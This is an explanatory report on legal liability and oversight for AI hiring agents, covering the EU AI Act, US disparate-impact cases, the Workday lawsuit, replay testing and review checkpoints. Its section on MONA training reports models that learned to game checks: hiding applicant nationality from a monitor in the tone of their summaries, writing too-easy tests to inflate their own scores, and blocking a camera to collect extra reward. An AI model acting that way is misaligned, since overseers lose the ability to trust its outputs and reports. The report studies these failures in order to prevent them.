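A system that profiles people is always high-risk, even if it also fits one of the four descriptions. Profiling means automatically using personal data to evaluate someone, for example by predicting her performance at work. An agent that scores job applicants from 1 to 10 does this, so it is high-risk even if its vendor argues that shortlisting is a preparatory task because a manager makes the assessment that counts.

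The exemption therefore mostly separates handling documents from evaluating people. This distinction is sensible, but it exempts some steps that influence decisions. For example, a separate program that only converts applications into text probably performs a narrow procedural task. Failing on scanned files, like the 40 that the hiring agent couldn't open, wouldn't change this, because the classification depends on what the provider intends the program to do.

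Intended purpose is also hard to pin down for an AI agent that can do almost any office work. The European Commission published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) for consultation in May. Under the draft, if a provider presents a system as broadly useful and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission would treat those uses as part of the system's intended purpose, particularly where they are feasible and foreseeable. A provider whose advertising shows the agent sorting CVs couldn't rely on terms of service that forbid its use in recruitment.

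The employer may also take on the duties of a provider if it takes a general agent that nobody has classified as high-risk and changes its purpose to selecting applicants. A manager who types "find me ten good candidates" into a general-purpose assistant may not realise that the employer could be taking on those duties.

The draft guidelines aren't binding, and only the Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. The provider first assesses its own product, under the supervision of national authorities. The duties for listed uses such as hiring were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027. It has also postponed the duties for AI in regulated products, such as safety components, from August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

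### A fair total and an unfair test

US discrimination law applies to preliminary steps on different grounds. Under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, a practice that looks neutral can be unlawful if it disproportionately excludes people of one race or sex and isn't related to the job. Lawyers call this disparate impact. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), the Supreme Court had to decide whether to look for it in each step or only in the result.

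A Connecticut state agency required candidates for permanent supervisor posts to pass a written exam. The state set the pass mark at 65, apparently to reduce the exam's effect on Black candidates, whose average score was lower. Four Black employees who had worked as provisional supervisors for almost two years failed the exam. This ruled them out for the permanent posts, so they sued. About a month before the trial, the state chose whom to promote from those who had passed.

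| | Black candidates | White candidates | Black rate relative to white rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Took the exam | 48 | 259 | – |
| Passed | 26 (54.2%) | 206 (79.5%) | 0.68 |
| Promoted, among those who passed | 11 (42.3%) | 35 (17.0%) | 2.49 |
| Promoted, among all who took the exam | 11 (22.9%) | 35 (13.5%) | 1.70 |

The exam failed the four-fifths rule, but the later promotions more than offset the disparity. The state argued that this overall result, the "bottom line", was a complete defence.

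The court disagreed by five votes to four. Title VII forbids employers to classify people in ways that deprive "any individual" of employment opportunities because of race. Promoting 11 other Black candidates did not help the four who had failed. If Black candidates had passed at the white rate, about 12 more of them would have reached the second stage. The state could still win only by showing that the exam measured skills the job required.

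The ruling depended heavily on the word "opportunities". The majority accepted that a neighbouring provision on hiring and firing might, on its own, have supported the state's focus on the overall result.

Justice Lewis Powell, writing for the four dissenters, argued that because the plaintiffs had used group figures from one stage to prove discrimination, the state should have been free to answer with group figures from the whole process. He also warned that employers might abandon tests or adopt quotas.

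Both sides have a point. The final figures are a reasonable way to check whether a process disadvantages a group, but a poor way to check whether an excluded person had a fair chance. If an employer makes up for a bad exam by favouring other members of the same group, the people who failed it are still excluded.

Powell also raised the possibility, in a footnote, that an employer could stop using the test as a barrier and include the score as one factor in a single overall decision. As he read the majority's reasoning, only the actual hiring or promotion figures would then count.

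An employer could easily do this with an AI agent. A rule that rejects everyone who scores below 7 is a pass-fail barrier like the exam. If the agent instead sends every score to the manager as advice, there is no identifiable barrier, but she may follow the scores so closely that the same people are rejected. Many participants in the résumé experiment followed biased recommendations that closely.

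Congress dealt with part of this problem in 1991. Plaintiffs generally have to identify the particular practice that caused the disparity, but if they show that the parts of a process can't be separated for analysis, a court can treat the whole process as one practice. This might apply to an AI agent that makes many small choices, although an employer with detailed logs could argue that those choices can be separated.

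### The Justice Department's narrower reading

The US government now takes a much narrower view of disparate impact. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion from the part of the Justice Department that advises the executive branch, sets three limits on these claims:

- The employer has to show only that a practice is a rational way of serving a valid business purpose, and selection procedures such as aptitude tests and background checks count as job-related unless someone shows otherwise.
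- The person suing has to show that the specific practice caused the disparity, rather than outside factors or the employer's other practices.
- She also has to identify an alternative that would cause less disparity and work equally well for the employer, taking cost into account.

The opinion's main argument is that fear of liability pushes employers to discriminate by race. Its example is New Haven, Connecticut, which threw out the results of a firefighter promotion exam because white candidates had done better. On this view, disparate impact should serve only to uncover likely intentional discrimination.

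The incentive is real, but the opinion's remedy is drastic. The 1991 statute requires a practice to be "job related" and "consistent with business necessity". Reading "necessity" as "helpful" would make that standard very easy to meet, and the Connecticut exam would probably have met it.

The opinion can guide federal enforcement, but it can't overrule the Supreme Court or stop applicants from suing. It also doesn't require them to wait for the final decision, and its second limit requires them to identify a particular step. Proving the case is then difficult, because an applicant who suspects an AI agent would need to know which of its criteria caused the disparity and what would have happened under a different criterion. She usually has access to neither the agent nor its records.

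The opinion also criticises the federal guidelines that contain the four-fifths rule. It expressly does not address age discrimination, which matters for the most important current lawsuit about AI screening.

### Suing the company that made the screener

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's recruitment software and got none. He submitted one application at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected within an hour. He sued Workday in 2023, claiming that its tools discriminated by race, age and disability. Workday replied that, as a software vendor, it wasn't covered by laws aimed at employers.

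The US District Court for the Northern District of California, in its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), let Mobley's case against Workday continue. Federal discrimination laws define an employer to include its agents, meaning people or companies that act for it. The court found that Mobley had plausibly alleged that employers delegated part of their traditional role to Workday, namely rejecting applicants or moving them towards an interview. It made no difference to the court that software did this work instead of a person.

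At the hearing, Judge Rita Lin described a hypothetical vendor that knowingly supplies employers with a tool that rejects everyone who attended a historically Black college, without telling them. Workday's lawyer accepted that an employer would have to know this to be liable for intentional discrimination, so if the vendor weren't liable, nobody would be. In the SCHUFA case too, the organisation that made the final decision might not know what had gone wrong, and the one that did know could say it hadn't decided anything.

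The judge also said that a vendor is no more responsible than the maker of a spreadsheet if its software only applies criteria that the employer chose. This exception probably would not cover an AI agent told to find ten good candidates, because the agent has to decide what "good" means.

In May 2025 the judge allowed other applicants over 40 to join the age discrimination claim against Workday. Workday objected that it didn't recommend anyone and that its AI couldn't reject applicants without the employer's involvement. In its *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025), the district court answered that a tool can take part in a decision without automatically rejecting anyone. An applicant belongs to the group if Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened their application, the result wasn't a recommendation to hire, and either the employer received that result or Workday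 automatically rejected them.

This definition covers ordering as well as screening. The members don't have to show that they would have got the job, at least when they ask the court to stop the practice instead of awarding damages, because the injury is having to compete on unequal terms. To win, they still have to prove that a specific practice caused a significant disadvantage for older applicants.

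In March 2026 the judge rejected Workday's argument that federal age discrimination law doesn't let job applicants bring disparate-impact claims. According to HR Dive (2026), two federal appeals courts elsewhere have held that the law doesn't allow such claims, so a higher court could still disagree with her. *Workday, AI Hiring Plaintiffs Dispute Need For Immediate Appeal* (Mealey's, 2026) reported in April that the two sides had finished arguing over whether an appeals court should consider the question immediately.

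A ruling on 22 June also let claims under California law proceed, Hoff (2026) reported in *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit*. Many of the applicants neither lived in California nor applied for jobs there, but they alleged that Workday designed and ran the tools from its headquarters in the state. Lawyers on *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, a podcast from the law firm Duane Morris, explained that a vendor acting as an employer's agent can be directly liable under California law, even if the employer would not be. The judge dismissed a new claim about Asian American applicants because the plaintiffs had added it without permission.

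None of these rulings decides whether Workday's tools discriminated. On 10 November 2026 the company asked the judge to break up the age-discrimination group, which more than 15,000 people had joined, and not to let the plaintiffs represent much larger classes of applicants. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday argues that there is no evidence its AI ever scored most of the people who joined, that each employer decides whom to reject, and that the plaintiffs' expert didn't analyse age because the data doesn't record it. The judge will hear both requests on 9 March 2027.

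The missing age data could be a serious problem for the plaintiffs. Workday also points out that they describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, at the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and at nearly 500 that hadn't. This argument is weaker, because most applications end that way anyway. If a feature halved an applicant's chance of an interview from 4% to 2%, she would be rejected or hear nothing about 98 times in 100 instead of 96, and she couldn't detect that difference from her own experience. Detecting it would require comparing many applicants' scores and results.

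### City and state rules

Some US cities and states have written rules specifically for automated tools, and a few words in each determine which preliminary steps it covers.

New York City's Local Law 144 explicitly regulates the screening of candidates for jobs and promotions. It covers tools that produce a score, classification or recommendation and "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. Employers must commission an independent bias audit, publish a summary and notify candidates. *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) reports penalties of up to $1,500 per violation per day.

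The city's rules define "substantially assist or replace" narrowly. A tool meets this definition only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. A score that counts for 40% of a decision, alongside two other criteria at 30% each, is covered. If the score counts for 30% and the others for 35% each, it isn't, although it could still decide between close candidates. Many employers don't use explicit weights, so it may be hard to prove whether the rules cover them.

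The AI law that Colorado passed in 2024, and postponed before it took effect, used a much wider test. It covered systems that were a "substantial factor" in important decisions, meaning they assisted the decision and were capable of altering its outcome. This comes close to a test of whether a step has influence. But almost any ranking is capable of altering an outcome, so the test covered many steps that hardly matter along with more of those that do.

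Since October 2025, California's employment discrimination regulations have covered computer systems that make a decision about an employment benefit or help a person make one, which includes screening and ranking. The state's privacy regulations, by contrast, cover technology used for important decisions only when it replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. They don't apply if a person knows how to interpret the output, considers it with other relevant information and has the authority to change the decision. Businesses already using covered technology have to comply from January 2027.

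The hiring manager might meet that standard for the ten applicants whose files she reads. She seems less likely to meet it for the 950 whose files she never sees, but an employer might argue that hiring is a single decision and that she was involved in it.

Mills reports that since October 2026 Connecticut law has barred employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims, so an employer there can't avoid responsibility by blaming the agent.

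### What someone has to prove

Most of these rules can reach a preliminary step, but they require different kinds of proof.

| Rule | Preliminary steps it can reach | What someone has to show |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22 | Automated scoring, and probably screening | The later decider drew strongly on the result |
| EU AI Act | Filtering applications and evaluating candidates | The system's intended purpose, with no need to show harm |
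| Title VII | A test or another specific practice | It disproportionately excluded a group; the employer can answer that it is job-related |
| Agency claims against vendors | Scoring, sorting, ranking and screening | The employer delegated part of hiring, and the tool caused unlawful discrimination |
| New York City's Local Law 144 | Screening | The output replaced or outweighed other considerations |
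| California's privacy regulations | Steps without real human involvement | Nobody with the knowledge and authority to change the result considered it properly |

Rules that apply before anyone complains, such as the AI Act and New York's audit requirement, help most when applicants can't see what happened to them. But these rules rely heavily on companies to classify their own tools honestly. Lawsuits don't rely on that, but they require evidence that the employer or vendor usually holds.

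US discrimination law also does little to help applicants rejected because of ordinary mistakes. If the agent rejected the four well-suited applicants because of random scoring errors that affected every group equally, they would have no disparate-impact claim. In the EU, they might be able to contest the result under Article 22, because that right doesn't depend on discrimination.

Gating is the hardest step to challenge. An applicant whose file reached the manager a day after someone else was offered the job may have had an excellent score, and nobody rejected her. She could argue that the delay deprived her of an opportunity, but she would first have to find out that her file was delayed, and then show that the agent tended to delay files from people like her.

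## What oversight of intermediate steps requires

An applicant who suspects that an early step kept her from getting the job can rarely test this, but the company can, by running its agent again. Oversight of individual steps depends on this kind of test, because without it the company has to check every step or guess which ones matter.

### Redoing one step

Replay measures how much a step influences the outcome. The company keeps the same inputs, redoes that step in another reasonable way, reruns the later steps and counts how often the outcome changes. In the hiring example, it could replace the rule that favours years of experience with the one that favours the written exercise, rerun the ranking 100 times and count how often a different applicant comes first.

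Some of those changes would have happened anyway. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, notes that hosted language models can give different answers to identical inputs, even at the setting that should prevent this. The company therefore has to rerun the original rule as well. Suppose a different applicant comes first in 40 of 100 reruns with the new rule and in 25 of 100 with the old one. The new rule accounts for only the extra 15 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 13 points for this many reruns. The 25 changes under the old rule also show that chance alone often decides who comes first.

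*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) shows how much this comparison matters. Canale and Soulis collected 62 failed runs by AI agents doing back-office work for a simulated online shop, such as paying refunds for late deliveries. They restored each run to a chosen step, replaced one action and let the same agent carry on. When they restarted the runs at random steps and changed nothing, the agents succeeded 27.7% of the time. A model tested as a troubleshooter could therefore have got credit for recoveries that needed no correction, so they compared each correction with restarts from the same step that kept the agent's original action. Compared with those restarts, the best of the 13 models raised success by 51 points, to 56%, though its lead over the other models could be due to chance.

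To redo a step, the company needs the exact state from which the agent acted. According to Shah, this state includes the agent's instructions, the descriptions of its tools and the full history of messages and results. A hiring company would also need the model version, any random draws and the rejected applications. A log entry that reads "shortlisted 50 of 1,000" does not contain enough information to redo the step. Storage is cheap, but the company would hold personal data on the 950 people it turned down, and it could not redo the step if the vendor withdrew the model.

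A company can't replay the manager's decision, because once she has read ten files and chosen someone, she can't choose again as if she had never seen them. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026), a study of conversations with language models, handles a similar problem by changing one of the model's replies and then repeating the user's recorded messages unchanged. This method shows what would have happened only if the user would have sent the same messages after the changed reply. In hiring, it is safer to end the replay at the list of ten. A company that wants to know how the list affects the final choice could give the alternative lists to other managers.

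Changing an early step also changes the steps after it. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) reports an experiment that removed the first action a web-browsing agent had chosen and compared the new run with the original. Over the next three steps, the actions in the two runs matched only 22% to 28% of the time. An unimportant early step can therefore look influential, because redoing it gives every later step another chance to come out differently. Shah's remedy is to find the last step at which a fresh attempt still changes the result. A check after that step comes too late to affect the outcome.

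Replaying a step can also understate its influence. *Thought Branches* (2025) reports that when researchers remove a sentence from a model's written reasoning, the same idea often reappears later. If a company deletes "penalise career gaps" from its agent's criteria, the agent may still penalise gaps when it ranks the shortlist. Replaying the process without that criterion would then change the ranking little, even though the penalty strongly affects it.

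A step's apparent importance can be misleading. *Bridge Evidence* (2026) tested a search agent by deleting one document at a time from the ten it saw and replaying the rest of the search. A document's relevance score did not predict how much its removal affected the result. But replay takes more computation than judging steps by eye, because it needs many runs. *Thought Anchors* (2025) used 100 reruns for every sentence of a model's reasoning.

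The influences of several steps need not add up to one, because steps interact. For example, two checks might both wrongly reject a good applicant, though either would pass her if the company redid it.

| | Redo one check | Redo both |
|---|---|---|
| It takes two rejections to exclude her | She gets through | She gets through |
| One rejection is enough to exclude her | She is still out | She gets through |

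Each check has an influence of 1 in the top row, for a total of 2, and an influence of 0 in the bottom row, even though the two checks together fully determined the outcome there.

The Shapley value, a formula from game theory, resolves this by averaging what each step adds across every order in which someone could redo the steps. It gives each check half the credit in both rows. On an artificial example with a known answer, Shah's version gave two equally responsible steps 0.44 and 0.45. Ten steps have 3.6 million possible orders, so a company would have to estimate the values from a sample of orders. The company needs these values only to divide up blame. To decide what to review, it can redo likely pairs of steps as well as single ones, which would catch the case in the bottom row.

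### The manager's share of the decision

A related measure looks at the person instead of the step. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, define human responsibility as the share of the uncertainty about an outcome that remains once you know what the automation produced:

*H*(*Z* | *Y*) / *H*(*Z*),

where *Z* is the outcome, *Y* is the automation's output and *H* is entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty. The result is 0 if the automation's output completely determines the outcome and 1 if it tells you nothing about it.

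If each of the 1,000 applicants is equally likely to get the job before the agent starts, the uncertainty is log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits. After the agent picks ten people, log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, remain if the manager is equally likely to hire any of them. Her share of the decision is then one-third. If she hires the top-ranked person 70% of the time and otherwise chooses evenly among the other nine, her share falls to about 18%.

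Douer and Meyer applied the measure to a mathematical model of a weapon system that classifies objects as targets or non-targets, with a person who always makes the final decision on whether to fire. When the system is more than twice as good as the person at telling targets from other objects, the person's share drops below 20%. The model assumes a perfectly rational operator who knows how good the system is, and no real operators took part. Douer and Meyer conclude that a policy of keeping a human in the loop can be misleading.

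A manager can get a high score without using good judgement. If she tossed a coin for every applicant, she would score 100%, because her choices would be unrelated to the agent's output. Estimating the score also requires records of many decisions made under the same set-up, which a company that hires one accountant a year won't have.

### Reading the rejected applications

Neither measure can show whether the agent rejected well-suited applicants, and because of selective labels, the company's results can't either. Someone therefore has to read rejected applications. The table assumes that four of the 950 applicants are well suited and that whoever reads their applications will recognise this.

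| Rejected files read, chosen at random | Reading time | Chance of finding at least one of the four |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 hours | 36% |
| 200 | 10 hours | 61% |
| 300 | 15 hours | 78% |
| 500 | 25 hours | 95% |

Finding no well-suited applicants in a sample of 100 rejected files proves very little. If the agent had rejected 26 well-suited applicants, it would have found only 16 of 42, or 38%, instead of 80%. A sample of 100 would still miss all 26 about one time in 20.

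Researchers who review medical and environmental evidence face this problem. Their searches return thousands of papers, software puts the likeliest ones first, and people stop reading at some point. *Computer-assisted screening in systematic evidence synthesis requires robust and well-evaluated stopping criteria* notes that nobody knows the true recall, or share of relevant papers found, until someone has read everything. It recommends that reviewers who stop early aim for a stated level of recall and say how confident they are of having reached it. *Statistical stopping criteria for automated screening in systematic reviews* (Callaghan and Müller-Hansen, 2020) develops a statistical method for deciding when to stop.

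Many reviewers don't follow this advice. *Artificial Intelligence and Automation in Evidence Synthesis* examined 96 reviews in which software had excluded papers that no person had read. The reviewers didn't state their stopping rule in 57 of them, and they discussed the biases or limits of excluding papers this way in only seven. The usual benchmark in the field is a recall of at least 95%, well above the hiring agent's 80%.

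The recall a screening step needs depends on how much the missed items would change the result. *Measuring the impact of screening automation on meta-analyses of diagnostic test accuracy* recommends that reviewers decide in advance how far missed studies may shift their final estimate. Likewise, a company with one vacancy could accept a recall that would be too low for a hospital short of nurses.

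A company that uses the same screen repeatedly can spread the reading over several rounds. If the agent misses four people each round, reading 70 randomly chosen rejected files after each of ten rounds gives a 95% chance of finding at least one of them. That takes three and a half hours a round instead of 25. But the discovery comes too late for most of the people the agent missed, and the method works only if the agent stays the same between rounds.

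Pooled samples also give only a rough estimate of how many people the agent misses. *When to stop reviewing* describes a researcher who finds five relevant papers in a random sample of 100 and infers that a collection of 10,000 contains about 500. By a standard calculation, the true number could be anywhere from about 160 to 1,100.

Reading the files just below the cut-off turns up far more of the good applicants the agent missed than reading random files does. Under the bell-curve assumptions used earlier for screening, about 90% of the well-suited people the agent misses will be among the next 100 in its ranking. Someone who read those 100 files would usually find at least three of the four, while 100 random files would contain 0.4 of them on average.

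This method fails when the agent has badly misjudged someone. An applicant with an unusual career could be near the bottom of the ranking, and one whose file the agent couldn't open might not be ranked at all. It therefore makes sense to read, say, 70 files from just below the cut-off and 30 at random from the rest. The company should also mix in some shortlisted files and hide the agent's verdicts, because a reader who knows that every file was rejected will tend to find reasons to reject them.

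### Making early steps matter less

A company can also change the process so that no single early step settles so much.

When applicants' scores are too close to separate, the company can put them in random order. Shuffling doesn't remove the advantage of first place, but it stops the same kinds of people from getting it every time. If the applicants weren't really equal, though, shuffling hurts the stronger ones. In the example of the busy manager, it would cut the stronger applicant's chance of an interview from 45% to 37.5%. To find out who counts as nearly equal, the company can score everyone several times and treat people who swap places between runs as tied. It can also use a lottery at the cut-off, where 90 people with a score of 7 were competing for 20 places. Each of them would have a 22% chance, whereas sorting by arrival time favours whoever applied first.

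A second route lets people reach the manager without passing the agent's screen. The recruiters in the Danish study had one, since they could search the whole database. A company might instead reserve ten of its 50 shortlist places for the people who do best on a written exercise, whatever the agent thinks of their applications. It would then lose the people ranked 41st to 50th. On the same bell-curve assumptions, about one of them would be well suited, so the exercise is worthwhile only if it finds more than one. Someone also has to mark it. Adding ten places to the list would avoid that loss but take the manager another half an hour to read. Some second routes are also unfair. Employee referrals, for example, favour people who already know someone at the company.

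A right to reopen lets a rejected applicant ask for a second look, as European data protection law already allows in some cases. If one in ten of the 950 asked, someone would have to read 95 files, which would take nearly five hours. If well-suited people are no more likely to ask than anyone else, those files would include 0.4 well-suited applicants on average, the same as a random sample of that size. The right is more useful if the company gives reasons. For example, an applicant who learns that the agent couldn't open her file can send another copy. The company has to delay its offer while people respond, and it may lose its favourite candidate to a faster employer.

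Using a different system at each stage helps only to the extent that the systems make different mistakes, and language models make many of the same ones. One of the systems may also be less accurate than the other. In the earlier table, lowering a score's correlation with suitability from 0.9 to 0.7 cuts the best applicant's chance of making a shortlist of 50 from 99% to 80%. The company then has to buy, test and maintain two systems. It would probably get more for its money by collecting new evidence at one of the stages.

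### What it costs to require equal pass rates at every stage

Since small disparities compound, a company might require fairness at every step. In *The Price of Local Fairness in Multistage Selection*, Emelianov, Arvanitakis and colleagues (2019) calculated how much this can reduce precision, the share of selected people who turn out to be good. They compared the highest precision achievable when two groups must have equal pass rates at every stage with the highest achievable when the rates must be equal only in the final selection. The "price" in the title is the precision under the end-only rule divided by the precision under the every-stage rule.

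A small example shows why the price can be above 1. Suppose each of two groups has 100 applicants, 20 of whom would do the job well. The company can interview 60 people and will hire ten from each group. Interviews always reveal who would do the job well. CVs reveal this perfectly in group A but not at all in group B, so the table's figures are based on one in five group B interviewees being good.

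| | Interviews, A and B | Good hires from A | Good hires from B | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal pass rates at every stage | 30 and 30 | 10 | 6 | 80% |
| Equal pass rates only at the end | 10 and 50 | 10 | 10 | 100% |

The ratio here is 1 / 0.80, or 1.25. When the rule applies only at the end, the company can interview more people from the group whose CVs are hard to judge and still give each group ten jobs.

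Emelianov and colleagues tested the end-only and every-stage rules on two-stage selection, using data on income, criminal reoffending and credit. In some cases, the share of selected people who were good was 1.6 times as high under the end-only rule, equivalent to 80% rather than 50%. This ratio tended to be highest when the selector learned people's groups only at the second stage. The selector can then make up for earlier imbalances under the end-only rule, but has to choose cautiously at the start under the every-stage rule.

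Under the end-only rule, the two groups' pass rates at the first stage sometimes differed by as much as 60 percentage points. This was also a serious drawback, because equal totals at the end don't help the people excluded earlier, as in the Connecticut exam case. In most of the tests, though, at least one of the two drawbacks was small, so a company could get fairly equal stages and nearly the best precision together.

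The calculation assumes that the selector knows exactly how each characteristic relates to being a good candidate, which no employer does. It is still a good reason not to require equal results at every step automatically. The loss comes from rules that fix the results, whereas a company loses almost nothing by measuring pass rates at every step and looking into any large gap.

### Approving steps during training

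Developers can influence an agent's intermediate steps through training. They often use reinforcement learning, in which the agent attempts a task many times and the training strengthens whatever behaviour led to a high reward. This normally includes early steps that led to a reward later. A hiring agent rewarded whenever managers accept its lists could therefore learn to include weak applicants to make the one it recommends look better.

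Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a training method that removes this incentive. In ordinary training, the agent learns to choose the action at step *t* that gives the highest expected value of

*r*ₜ + *r*ₜ₊₁ + … + *r*ₙ,

the rewards for that step and every later one. In MONA it learns to maximise only

*r*ₜ + *a*ₜ,

where *a*ₜ is an overseer's approval of the step, based on how useful she expects it to be for the rest of the task. She has to decide this without seeing how things turn out. The agent can still learn to plan ahead, but a step earns nothing from a later payoff that the overseer didn't foresee.

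One of their experiments closely resembles the case of an agent that writes summaries for a manager. A language model rewrote loan applications to leave out the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected each one using only the rewritten text. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while cash flow predicted it 70% of the time.

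With ordinary training, the model learned to hide the applicant's nationality in the tone of the summary. It described the same finances favourably for a Welsh applicant and doubtfully for an English one, and the monitor didn't detect this. When the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications, the model's decisions became much less accurate, which showed that it was using the hidden information. The model trained with MONA did not use nationality, and it scored about as well as possible without it.

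In a second experiment, a model wrote tests for a computer program and then wrote the program to pass them. Ordinary training taught it to write tests that were correct but far too easy, so its measured score was high but its programs did badly on a separate set of better tests. The MONA version had a lower measured score but wrote better programs. In the third experiment, set in a grid world, the agent was supposed to push one box into a hole in view of a camera. With ordinary training, but not with MONA, it learned to block the camera and collect the reward for two boxes.

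Approval of a step has to be based on a prediction of how well it will work, not on its observed result. When Farquhar and colleagues based approval on how a fixed copy of the model decided each loan, the hidden signals came back, because a summary that leaked the applicant's nationality led to better results and was therefore approved.

MONA's main drawback is that the agent can't learn strategies that are good for reasons the overseer doesn't understand. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a famous move in the board game Go, played by the program AlphaGo, that experts at first mistook for a blunder. An agent trained with MONA would probably never learn such a move. The method also doesn't prevent a single bad action that wins approval, so each step has to be small enough for the overseer to judge. She could assess one rejection and the reason for it, but probably not a shortlist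 of 50 drawn from 1,000 files.

The evidence for MONA is limited to a toy grid world and two-step tasks with Gemini 1.5 Flash, now an old model. Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of early 2025, because the stakes were low enough for ordinary monitoring. Only whoever trains a model can apply the method, so an employer that buys a finished model can't use it.

### Checks at set points

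Nobody can approve every action an agent takes, and the approval rates for permission prompts suggest that people who try soon stop looking. But much of the step-level oversight described so far doesn't involve approving actions while the agent works. MONA's approvals happen during training, and a company can do its replays and sampling afterwards. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, call this kind of work systemic oversight, in which people look at many cases together to correct the system. They distinguish it from real-time oversight, where someone corrects a single output before it does harm.

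An organisation can also limit real-time oversight to a few points, chosen in advance, at which the agent must stop and ask. The choice depends on how risky, sensitive or hard to reverse the next action is. Singapore's governance framework for AI agents, for instance, calls for checkpoints before high-stakes decisions and irreversible actions, when an agent behaves unusually, and at limits that users have set. People can review less important actions in batches. The organisation can remove checkpoints as the agent proves reliable, although Zhu and Cai would widen an agent's powers only if there is evidence that its operator can trace its actions, detect failures and recover from them safely.

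Canale and Soulis tested checks of this kind using AI supervisors instead of people. Each supervisor saw the run only when the agent was about to do something irreversible, such as pay a refund or send an email, and could replace one action per run. This happened an average of 17 times per run. In the 62 runs that were heading for failure, the five supervisors raised the success rate by 31 to 46 percentage points. Each also interrupted between one and eight of the 25 runs that were going well, with almost no effect on the results. The test covered only unintentional mistakes by small models in a simulation, and a human supervisor might pay less attention by the seventeenth request.

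The same study gives direct evidence against checking only the last step. When GPT-6.1 Sol could look back over a failed run and correct any one action, it raised the success rate by 45 points, compared with 28 points when it could correct only the final action. Checking the final action still helped, but the mistake that mattered had often happened earlier.

Checkpoints based on irreversibility would miss much of what matters in hiring. Producing a shortlist is routine and doesn't look irreversible, because the agent can rewrite the list at any time. Leaving a candidate off it becomes irreversible only when someone else has the job. When the company chooses where to put checkpoints, it also has to consider how much each step influences who is hired.

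### Which steps to review

The earlier rule for when an agent should ask a question compared the expected loss from a mistake with the cost of asking. A similar rule works for choosing steps to review. A review is worth its cost *c* when

*p* · *v* · (1 − *g*) · *d* · *L* > *c*.

Here *p* is the chance that the agent did the step badly, and *v* is the chance that the error changes what the next step or person receives. A later step corrects the error with probability *g*, the reviewer notices it with probability *d*, and *L* is the loss that remains after the company undoes whatever it can. Review is therefore most useful for steps that have a lot of influence, are hard to reverse and are unlikely to be corrected later. If a replay runs to the final decision, its result already includes later corrections, so the company should leave out (1 − *g*) to avoid counting them twice.

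Suppose the company loses $5,000 if it has to hire its second choice, and an hour of reading costs $100. The screen missed four of the 20 well-suited applicants, so if each of the 20 is equally likely to be the manager's first choice, there is a 20% chance that the screen missed that person. A reader who sees the first choice's file recognises that applicant 90% of the time. The figures for the scoring rule and the order of the files are guesses.

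| What the company reviews | Chance of an error that nobody corrects | Share of such errors the review catches | Expected benefit | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The scoring rule, before the agent uses it | 10% | 60% | $300 | $100 |
| The 100 files just below the cut-off | 20% | 81% | $810 | $500 |
| 100 random rejected files | 20% | 9.5% | $95 | $500 |
| All 950 rejected files | 20% | 90% | $900 | $4,750 |
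| The order of ten files that the manager reads in full | 1% | 60% | $30 | $50 |

On these figures, the company should check the scoring rule and read the files just below the cut-off. The benefits overlap, because a bad scoring rule is one reason good applicants end up below the cut-off, so adding them together would overstate the total benefit. Random sampling isn't worthwhile for a single round, but it can reveal a fault that the company would otherwise repeat in every later round.

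The table includes only the employer's losses. Rejected applicants also lose, and a company that ignores their losses will review too little. If many employers use the same screener, none of them has a financial reason to find out whether it keeps rejecting the same people.

Some steps are easier to redesign than to review. For example, a company could tell an agent to forward all the files together after the closing date, instead of having a reviewer study why it held back each one. The only drawback would be a wait of a few days.

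The company should set the checkpoints itself before the agent starts, because an agent that picks its own can leave some out by mistake. The company should also measure each step's influence again whenever the model or the instructions change, because a step that had little influence before may have a lot after the change.
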